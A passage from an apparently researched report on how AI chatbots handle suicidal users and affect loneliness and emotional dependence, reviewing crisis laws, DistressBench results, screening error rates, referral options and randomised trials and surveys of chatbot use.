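However, the clause concerns what the chatbot does and does not specify any clinical practice. An operator could perhaps comply by having the chatbot ask whether the user has a plan and whether someone could stay with them. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* expressly allows "automated or human mediated" referrals and does not define its "escalation procedures". A company could probably meet both laws without any employee reading a conversation. China goes further and requires providers to intervene in a crisis.

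It is also unclear whether these two laws apply to ChatGPT. Both cover systems designed to simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. ChatGPT can do much of this, but OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) more clearly applies to ChatGPT, because it covers publicly available AI that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction".

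Operators in Oregon and Georgia must publish the number of referrals they make each year, and those in Colorado must report on their protocols to the attorney general. The number of referrals will be a poor measure of safety. It could rise because the software has improved or because it has started flagging people who are merely sad, and it doesn't include the users the software missed or show what happened to those it referred. Users in Oregon can sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they suffer an injury or financial loss. In Georgia only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation.

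A chatbot that recognises a crisis may still handle the referral badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. Each reply was graded against criteria that clinicians had approved for that conversation, with the most important criteria given more weight. The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks, compared with 98.7% for the clinicians' own model answers. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of these conversations the model still offered another way to reach a person, but in 5.5% of them it offered none.

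Rein and colleagues tested the models themselves, without the banners that companies add to their apps. A banner controlled by separate software can supply a phone number that the model has left out, but it cannot calm the user. De-escalation was one of the models' main weaknesses, with the median model meeting only 46% of the criteria. Models also did worse when the user sent several messages rather than one, even though the user sent only three in almost all the longer conversations.

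### A worked example of screening errors

Every protocol depends on software that picks out a small number of people in danger from a very large number who are not, so even accurate software will raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are at risk, which is about 1.2 million people and leaves 798.8 million others. If the software detects 90% of those at risk, the share of flagged people who are really in danger depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags someone else.

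| Result in one week | If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the others | If it wrongly flags 1% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom it flags | 1.08 million | 1.08 million |
| People at risk whom it misses | 0.12 million | 0.12 million |
| Other people whom it flags | 0.80 million | 7.99 million |
| Share of flagged people who are at risk | 57% | 12% |

These error rates are assumptions for illustration, and OpenAI's real ones may be quite different. In the second column, the software is right about 99% of the people who are not at risk, yet seven of every eight flags are false alarms because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one.

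Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but if each conversation took five minutes to read and a reviewer spent 35 hours a week reading, OpenAI would need about 4,500 reviewers in the first case and 21,600 in the second. A "small team" could not do this, though it could cope if few users had a contact. If one user in a hundred had one, and those users were typical of the rest, about 45 reviewers would be enough in the first case. OpenAI could also reduce the work by flagging only the most alarming conversations, but it would then miss more people at risk, and reviewers could not catch them because they see only flagged conversations.

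How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A needless banner irritates a novelist for a second, so Anthropic can use software that raises many false alarms. Alerting a parent needlessly may frighten them and damage their teenager's trust. If police visited everyone the software flagged in the second case, they would make about eight million unnecessary visits a week.

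### Referral to a crisis line

Referring users to a crisis line is the cheapest response for a chatbot company and the least intrusive for the user, who decides whether to call and can remain anonymous. There is reasonable evidence that crisis lines help those who call. Madelyn Gould, John Kalafat and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers in the United States for *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007). The callers' intent to die fell during the call, and those the researchers reached again felt less hopeless in the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have happened without the calls.

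The weakness of these referrals is that people may not follow them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (2019), Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock studied users of Koko, a peer support app, whose posts software had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Many of the others said they just wanted to chat, or their thoughts were too intense.

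The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was stopping them and responded to the answer. Those users were 23% more likely to report, a few hours later, that they had used a crisis service. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and Koko was not a modern chatbot that people had confided in for months. But the finding suggests that a chatbot should discuss a user's reluctance as well as display a phone number. Koko now provides the safety plan that Claude's banner offers.

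Many people who might benefit from a referral never get one. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported Colorado's law, cites a national study of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from generative AI. More than 40% of them had never received a referral from the AI to professional help or crisis resources, though some may have had only minor problems.

Referring users to helplines also shifts the cost of supporting them to the helplines. Google has promised helplines $30 million over three years, and Anthropic warns users that they may have to wait for a helpline to answer.

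### Handover to a live counsellor

A chatbot could instead connect the user directly to a counsellor in the same window, which would remove the step at which many people give up. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Gemini's panel can open a chat with a hotline, but the user still has to choose to start it.

The counsellor would need to know what had happened. Anthropic sends helplines nothing from a user's conversations, which protects privacy but means that a person in distress must explain everything again. A company could ask the user for permission to pass on a summary. But a user who chose a chatbot to avoid talking to a person may leave when a counsellor appears.

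There are also too few counsellors. The 988 line received about 16.5 million calls, texts and chats in its first three years, or roughly 100,000 a week. In the first case of the screening example, the software flags 1.88 million users worldwide each week. If a tenth of them were Americans who accepted a handover, the line's workload would almost triple. Handover is more realistic for a small mental-health service such as Kai, which already has a support team.

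### Review by clinicians afterwards

Clinicians can also read conversations later, as Therabot's team did, to correct bad advice and find faults in the chatbot. At ChatGPT's scale, clinicians could read only a sample, and they would usually be too late to help someone in immediate danger.

A random sample could also show how many people at risk the software misses, which reviewers who see only flagged conversations cannot discover. The sample would have to be large, because at a rate of 0.15%, one week of conversations from 10,000 users would include only about 15 people at risk. The loss of privacy would also be considerable, because strangers would read the private messages of thousands of people who were in no danger. Removing names helps, but people often reveal who they are in what they write.

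### A contact chosen in advance

The best evidence for involving a chosen contact comes from a trial with teenagers admitted to hospital because they were suicidal. Cheryl King and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention*, followed up 448 of them. All had received the usual treatment, and half had also nominated adults they trusted, whom staff trained and then telephoned every week for three months. Eleven to 14 years later, 13 of those who had received only the usual treatment had died, from suicide or other causes, compared with two of those who had nominated adults.

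The difference is striking, but it is based on 15 deaths, and the programme produced only small, brief benefits in its first year. The adults also had much more help than OpenAI gives a trusted contact, who receives an alert and a link to advice. The trial is a good reason to test something like Trusted Contact, and perhaps to give contacts more training, but it does not show that an alert alone saves lives.

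The company's main burden is reviewing conversations. Much of the rest falls on the contact, who may be asleep, abroad or in poor health. A frightened contact might shout at the user or call the police. An alert also reveals something very private, even without a transcript. Users accept this when they sign up, but they may feel differently months later, after a divorce or a quarrel, and forget to change the contact.

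### Emergency services

Only the emergency services can reach someone who is in immediate danger and refuses all other help. Meta alerts emergency services to Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide. It made more than 19,000 of these referrals worldwide in the year before its July 2026 announcement, and is building a similar system for conversations with Meta AI. Meta has not reported how often responders found someone in danger, or what happened next. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if it could not reach a parent.

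The public pays for these visits, and a mistaken one can do serious harm. In many places, armed police carry them out. According to a *Washington Post* database, about one in five people American police have shot dead since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness, although most of those encounters did not begin with a report about suicide. A visit can also lead to the person being hospitalised against their will. This sometimes saves a life, but a company that has only read someone's messages is poorly placed to judge when it is necessary.

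Fear of such consequences already keeps some people from telling their therapists about suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020), in *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden these thoughts. Seventy percent said they feared consequences outside therapy, above all being put in hospital. Nearly half said they would be more honest if they had less reason to fear this.

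Chatbot users may react in the same way, and they can switch to another service in seconds. Some may word their messages to avoid detection, as Adam Raine allegedly did. Trusted Contact should cause less of this than police visits would, because users choose the contact and see a warning before any alert goes out. OpenAI could check this by measuring how many users stop writing or remove their contact after seeing the warning.

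## The four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI

Crisis protocols don't help users who are never in danger but increasingly need a chatbot's company. To protect them, legislators need to know whether chatbots make people dependent or mainly attract people who are already lonely. A randomised experiment is the best way to find out. In the best-known one, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They first reported that speaking to the chatbot seemed slightly better for people than typing, but in a revised version of the paper they reported that neither how people communicated with it nor what they discussed had a significant effect.

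### How the experiment worked

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes. One group typed to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o and behaved as usual. The other two groups spoke to it. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be reserved and professional with one of these groups (the neutral voice) and warmer and more expressive in its tone and words with the other (the engaging voice).

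The researchers also assigned each person a type of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, to imitate the use of a companion chatbot. The rest received impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, which are closer to what people ask a general-purpose assistant. The three modes and three types of conversation made nine groups, which together exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

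The researchers asked participants to talk to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and measured four outcomes each week. They used standard questionnaires for loneliness and for contact with family and friends. To measure emotional dependence, they took questions about craving from a scale on dependence between people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. They used a separate scale for problematic use.

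The participants were American adults from an online research panel, with an average age of 40, and each received $100. About half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 72% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most were barely dependent. They were very different from the strongly attached users Chen and colleagues interviewed.

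Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981. They excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, sent too few messages or used the wrong mode, and others did not finish. Losing three-fifths of the participants weakens the randomisation. If typing bored people more than speaking did, for example, those still typing after four weeks would have been keener than those still speaking.

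### What the first version reported

The table shows the main results from the first version, published in March 2025. It gives differences in points between scores at the end of the experiment, adjusted for participants' starting scores, age and gender. The researchers also adjusted the comparisons between voice and text for the time each person spent using the chatbot. "Longer daily use" means an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much daily minutes varied among participants.

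| Outcome and scale | Average near the start | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | 3.23 | None reported | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

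All the differences are small. The largest, the 0.11-point reduction in dependence with the engaging voice, is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people scoring one point lower and the rest not changing.

In the abstract, the researchers wrote that voice chatbots at first appeared beneficial but that their advantages shrank with heavy use, especially with the neutral voice. People who spent a long time with that voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who spent as long typing.

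The results for conversation type were mixed. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence.

### Why the effects of voice disappeared

The revised abstract appears on MIT's page for Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The numbers of people and messages are unchanged, but the researchers now report that they detected no significant effects from the assigned conditions, even though the conversations differed between conditions. The association between heavier use and worse outcomes is the only main result that remains.

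The abstract gives no reason for the change, but the appendix to the first version suggests one. The researchers had analysed their data with two models. One used every weekly score, accounted for the five scores from each person not being independent, and showed no significant effect of voice or topic. The other used only the final scores, adjusted for the starting ones, and produced the effects in the table.

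The analysis appears to have counted every participant five times in that second model, which should have had one row of data for each of the 981 people. The output lists 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The model seems to have estimated nine quantities, which implies 4,905 rows, or five per person.

Counting each person five times leaves the size of a difference unchanged but makes the estimate look more than twice as precise as it is. The first version gave a probability of 0.005 that chance alone would produce a difference in loneliness as large as the one between neutral voice and text. With each person counted once, that probability would be about 0.2, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same correction removes the apparent effect of personal topics on dependence. The engaging voice's effect on dependence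 was larger and might still meet the threshold, but it was one of 16 such comparisons, and the model based on weekly scores did not confirm it.

Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot probably also made voice look better than it was. People who typed used ChatGPT for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 6.16 for those with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the typing group, while someone who spoke for six minutes was about average for the voice group. If keen users are also more likely to become dependent, comparing the two makes text look worse.

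The revision is a good reason to distrust advice based on the first version, such as a recommendation that companies offer voice to lonely users. Voice could still have an effect, since the experiment could have missed a small one and five minutes a day is little exposure. The MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, a page for general readers, still has the older conclusion that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence outcomes.

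### Why heavy users did worse

Whichever group they were in, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, had less contact with others, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The association with dependence was strong enough that it would probably remain if each participant were counted only once.

The link between longer use and loneliness is still a correlation, although it comes from a randomised experiment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak, but each person decided how long to continue after the required five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove the problem, because the break-up came later.

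Dependence could also lead to heavier use, because a person who has begun to need the chatbot will spend longer with it. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not tell people who already tended to depend on chatbots from those who developed the tendency in the first few days.

The experiment weakly tests whether time itself does harm. Researchers assigned the engaging voice at random, so it must have caused most of the extra time that group spent talking, unless different kinds of people dropped out of each group. If extra time were harmful, that group should have done worse than the people who typed, but it did not do significantly worse. However, the gap was less than two minutes a day, and speech may take longer than typing. A proper test would assign the time, perhaps by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

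Nobody in the experiment used ChatGPT very heavily. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. According to his parents' lawyers, Adam Raine was using it for nearly four hours a day. Even if the association is causal, it may not continue in a straight line up to that level.

If long sessions make people lonely, time limits or reminders to take breaks should help by shortening them. If people have long sessions because they are already lonely, a reminder would interrupt them without giving them anyone else to talk to. Either way, a sharp rise in someone's use could be a useful warning sign.

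Fang and colleagues also looked for traits and habits associated with worse outcomes. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it, and those who generally became strongly attached to others tended to be lonelier. Low dependence was common among people who had short personal chats, mostly small talk, with a chatbot that stayed emotionally distant and sometimes failed to recognize their discomfort. A company could not safely copy that inattention, because it would be dangerous with a suicidal user. The researchers called these analyses exploratory, and a chatbot's distance may reflect how little the user told it.

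### What a group without a chatbot would have shown

Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues warned against attributing these changes to ChatGPT, because the experiment had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Holidays, the time of year or answering the same questions every week could have caused both changes.

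For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it. The nine versions did not differ significantly, but that could be true whether all nine were harmless, harmful or helpful. Therabot's trial had a group without the chatbot but did not measure dependence.

### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI experiment, a trial at Princeton University included a group that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to either exchange text messages with Replika or play word games, in both cases for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve language and daily use of a device, but no relationship.

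Participants answered questionnaires four times, including a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question scale of social health, which covered topics such as whether they felt they belonged in their community. Researchers also interviewed them on the first and last days. The researchers found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people between using Replika and playing word games. With 183 participants, they could easily have missed a small effect in either direction, but they would probably have detected a large one.

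Guingrich and Graziano found more when they compared people within the Replika group. Those who wanted company or support at the start were more likely to anthropomorphise the chatbot, that is, to attribute human qualities such as consciousness to it. People who anthropomorphised it also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers suggested that wanting to connect leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which makes its effects carry over into the rest of their social lives.

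This could be good or bad for them. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot was to their relationships, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the neutral midpoint. A person who found Replika very helpful and another who found it very harmful would get the same score. The ratings were also people's own impressions, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to see the chatbot as human. A general tendency to give strong answers might explain some of the pattern, although it did not appear among people who played word games.

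The researchers also tested whether the chatbot was habit-forming by checking, four weeks after the trial ended, who was still using Replika and who was still playing word games. As they had predicted, Replika was not the more habit-forming; word games were, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is useful evidence against the idea that most people who try companion chatbots form a habit of using them. But it concerns habit, not emotional dependence, and a small number of Replika users could become dependent even if most of the group lost interest.

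### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial by psychologists at the University of British Columbia, in which 296 first-semester students did one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted another new student, chosen at random. Others talked to a chatbot that the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

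Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, said the result surprised the team, which had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student.

The result should worry companies that promote chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. But new students are an unusual group, because most of them are looking for friends and the stranger they talk to could become one. The choice is different for a housebound widower, or for someone with nobody to text at one in the morning. The trial measured loneliness, so it does not show whether any students came to depend on the chatbot.

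A study of severely lonely college students in China had a more favourable result. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that those who talked to Replika continuously were less lonely after one, three and five months. The chatbot may have helped these students when it did little for others because they had more room to improve and because five months is much longer than the other studies lasted. Severely lonely people also tend to become less lonely with time, so how much of the improvement can be attributed to Replika depends on how closely the comparison group resembled its users.

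Normal life is also becoming difficult to use as a comparison because it now includes chatbots. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks and had 60 of them use the internet and AI as usual. Comparing the other participants with this group can show what happens when people use AI more actively, but not what happens when they don't use it.

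### Changing how much the chatbot seeks a relationship

The MIT and OpenAI researchers varied the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials that varied relationship-seeking, or how strongly the chatbot tries to form a bond, which is closer to what critics fear. These trials used steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a particular behaviour, to set relationship-seeking at several levels, much as a drug trial compares doses.

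People generally preferred a chatbot that sought a relationship to one that was purely functional. Attachment was highest when relationship-seeking was set to a moderate 0.5, as were engagement, the sense that the AI was a friend and the wish for its company in future. At a setting of 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. The researchers suggest that effusive emotion, or claims to have had human experiences, put people off.

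These trials are the best evidence here that a company's design choices can change how attached its users become, though attachment is not the same as dependence. They do not contradict the revised MIT and OpenAI result, because making ChatGPT sound warmer for five minutes a day is a much weaker change than changing how much it behaves like someone seeking a relationship. They also suggest that a regulator who looked only for the most extravagant declarations of love could miss the designs that produce the strongest attachment.

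### Where the experiments agree

Two trials compared a chatbot with another daily activity, and neither found that the chatbot left people less lonely on average than the alternative did. The Princeton trial did not find that it left them lonelier either. The trials lasted two and three weeks, and most participants had not sought out a companion, so the results apply to typical people who try a chatbot briefly. Chatbots could still help some users and harm others, with the effects roughly cancelling out in the average.

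The MIT and OpenAI experiment and the Princeton trial both suggest that people respond very differently to the same chatbot. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. In the Princeton trial, those who saw it as more humanlike tended to perceive a greater social impact. Neither team assigned these attitudes, so they are more useful for deciding whom to study next than whom to protect.

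None of these trials included both a questionnaire on emotional dependence and a group that did not use chatbots. Assigning lonely people to use a companion chatbot for several hours a day for a year would be hard to justify. Researchers could more easily recruit people who already use one for hours, ask a randomly chosen half to cut down, and see whether they become less lonely or only miss the chatbot.

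## The twelve-month survey of loneliness and estimates of how many users are dependent

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists who worked together at the University of British Columbia, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year to see what happens to people who keep using chatbots for company. Trials lasting two to four weeks cannot show this. They report in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) that loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and that chatbot use predicted later feelings of emotional isolation, one kind of loneliness.

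### What the survey measured and found

Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Folk and Dunn surveyed them four times, at four-month intervals, asking how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the last survey. These purposes included advice on life decisions, regular social conversations and companionship. Between 26% and 30% had used chatbots this way in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. That share is well above the 10% of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, probably because many people ask about a career move or a house purchase without wanting comfort.

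The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others, and with a broader measure of social connection, which changes more slowly. People who felt more isolated or less connected tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later, but not significantly less connected.

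Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use had a small effect on later isolation, and that isolation had a similarly small effect on later use. A change in someone's chatbot use would therefore be a poor predictor of how isolated they would later feel. Small effects can still matter if they build up over years or across millions of users, but a one-year survey cannot show whether they do.

Dunn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that she would not expect a chatbot to reshape someone's whole self-image, which may be why only the more changeable measure showed an effect. The isolation result could also be a fluke. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution, and one positive result out of two is weak grounds for a law until someone replicates it.

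### Comparing people with themselves

In a single survey, heavy users might be lonelier only because shy people, or people who live alone, use chatbots more. Repeated surveys let researchers compare each person with their own average, which removes the effect of any difference between people that stays the same all year. These invented figures for two people illustrate the comparison.

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
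|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria: days of chatbot use a month | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Maria: isolation (0 to 10) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Tom: days of chatbot use a month | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tom: isolation (0 to 10) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Tom uses a chatbot far more than Maria and is far more isolated. But his answers never change, so researchers can't tell from them what would happen if he used it more or less. Maria's answers give a clue because they do change. In the third survey, she used a chatbot on three more days than her average, while her isolation was still low. Four months later, her isolation was 1.5 points above her average. This could be a coincidence, so researchers look for the same sequence across hundreds of people. They also check for the opposite sequence, in which isolation rises before chatbot use does.

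This method cannot rule out causes that change during the year. Maria might have lost her job shortly before the third survey, which gave her more time to chat, and then gradually lost touch with her colleagues. Her chatbot use would have risen before her isolation without causing it. Folk and Dunn asked about several such events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. None of them tended to lead to more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. The onset of depression or a slow drift away from friends is much harder to record as an event.

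Only 979 people, fewer than half, completed all four surveys. If people who became very isolated were more likely to stop answering, the study would have missed some of the people most relevant to its findings on loneliness. Folk thought the pattern suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be driving both chatbot use and loneliness.

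### How a comforting chatbot could leave someone lonelier

Folk's explanation is that people talk to an AI instead of having more rewarding conversations with other people. This is compatible with the evidence that chatbots are comforting at the time. In the two-week trial of first-semester students, the chatbot did not reduce loneliness more than a journal did, but it appeared to ease negative mood, according to UBC News. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, thinks chatbot users miss the chance to give support as well as receive it.

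There is little direct evidence that chatbots displace human relationships. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes experiments in which students who imagined using an emotionally skilled chatbot reported better psychological well-being but worse social well-being. Because they did not actually use the chatbot, their answers may reflect how they expect such a relationship to affect them.

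Chatbots may also affect loneliness through social anxiety. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, researchers surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers could not get a stable solution from a model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, so their results may partly reflect anxious students seeking more support from chatbots.

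Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In another of Dunn's experiments, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment

Feeling slightly more isolated falls far short of being dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely quoted figure for how many people have a serious problem. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Those users numbered around 1.2 million, the same as OpenAI's estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning, although the two groups only partly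 overlap.

OpenAI wrote a guide for classifying conversations, which distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. The main example OpenAI gives of a worrying pattern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence, although it concerns damage to the rest of a person's life more than distress when the chatbot is unavailable. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how strong the signs must be before it counts a user.

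An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT used software to look for such signs. According to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, the researchers used language models to check roughly 3 million voice conversations from 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users for 20 kinds of emotional cue, such as seeking support or using pet names. They then compared the results with survey answers from 4,076 of the users. This comparison is useful because someone might use a pet name as a joke.

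The figure for messages is lower than the figure for users because even attached users mostly write about other things. If they sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show attachment. They probably send more than average, which would make that share smaller.

OpenAI warns that later estimates may not be comparable with this one. Its system can miss people who never express their attachment. As with the suicide estimate, it will also wrongly flag some users, and outsiders cannot check the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access to real conversations among the main obstacles to independent research on how chatbots affect their users.

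The percentage also depends heavily on whom OpenAI counted. Most people use ChatGPT for work, study or looking things up. Pew's survey implies that roughly a fifth of American chatbot users seek emotional support from chatbots. If the same proportion held for ChatGPT users, and all the attached users were in that group, 0.75% of the group would be attached.

### Why questionnaires give higher figures

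Studies that survey people directly, or that look only at companion chatbots, give much higher estimates. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that 63% of the companion conversations it analysed contained at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance. The table compares this figure with other estimates.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Sign it looks for | Share |
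|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everyone using ChatGPT in a given week | Heightened attachment, judged from conversations | 0.15% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes | Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% |
| Milton and colleagues | Americans aged 18 to 25 who use chatbots at least weekly | Call themselves dependent, in any sense | 26% |
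| Nguyen and colleagues | Conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users | Turning to the AI itself for comfort or emotional support | 14% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same conversations | Any of 14 behaviours related to overreliance | 63% |

None of these figures is a representative estimate of emotional dependence, and much of the gap between them arises because they cover different groups of people. The people in the second row made up only 27% of American adult internet users, so those who would miss AI a lot were about 6.5% of the total, which is still more than 40 times OpenAI's figure.

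Different definitions of dependence largely explain the rest of the gap. Missing something a lot is a much weaker criterion than neglecting one's family for it. In Milton and colleagues' survey, at least half of those who called themselves dependent strongly disagreed that they were emotionally dependent. Chen and colleagues use a stricter scale, built for people with close ties to an AI, which includes the item "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life."

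Questionnaires can also reveal dependence that doesn't show in conversations. Someone may need ChatGPT every evening and never tell it so, but admit this to a researcher who asks. Other people may play down their dependence out of embarrassment, or not recognise it. A company could get a better estimate by sending a proper dependence questionnaire to a random sample of its users and comparing their answers with what its software had flagged.

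### When reliance becomes overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance as emotional reliance that is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. They do not treat heavy reliance alone as a problem. They list 14 behaviours that may be signs of overreliance, including deferring to the AI on emotional questions and being distressed after a conflict with it. They also list 35 kinds of harm, which they count only if the conversation links the harm to the AI, so a user merely telling a chatbot about a miserable day at work would not count.

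They applied this to 114 conversations donated by 110 adults, after removing any that were purely storytelling. At least three people read each conversation, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority accepted. Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed visible harm, mostly anger, sadness or other negative feelings, and six conversations showed dependency. One user felt guilty about not spending enough time with a chatbot that played a romantic partner. Chen and colleagues' scale also includes guilt about neglecting an AI, so other users probably feel this too. Another user was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The chatbot may have made her notice her loneliness without causing it.

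The 63% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking a character about its "life as a spy". Only five conversations included a statement that the user did not need to talk to other people. Of all users' messages, 10% showed any of the 14 behaviours, and 61% of those messages came from five conversations. An average across all users would largely hide the few who relied heavily on a chatbot.

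The study provides little evidence about how dependence develops. Among the 63 people whose chats carried usable dates, half had donated a history covering only a few hours or less. The researchers found compulsive returning once, but a short extract would be unlikely to show it. People willing to donate their private chats may also differ from those who are not.

Nguyen and colleagues think companies should respond to repeated patterns, and gently at first. For instance, if a user kept deferring to a chatbot about a relationship, the chatbot could ask what the user thought before giving an opinion. In tests, language models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. But a fifth of the test messages showed the behaviour being tested for, a much higher rate than in ordinary conversations, so a company should expect many more false alarms in practice.

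### Who appears most at risk

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and examined chats from some of them. Users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Despite the headline, this does not establish that the companions made anyone worse off, because unhappy people with few friends have more reason to seek out an AI companion.

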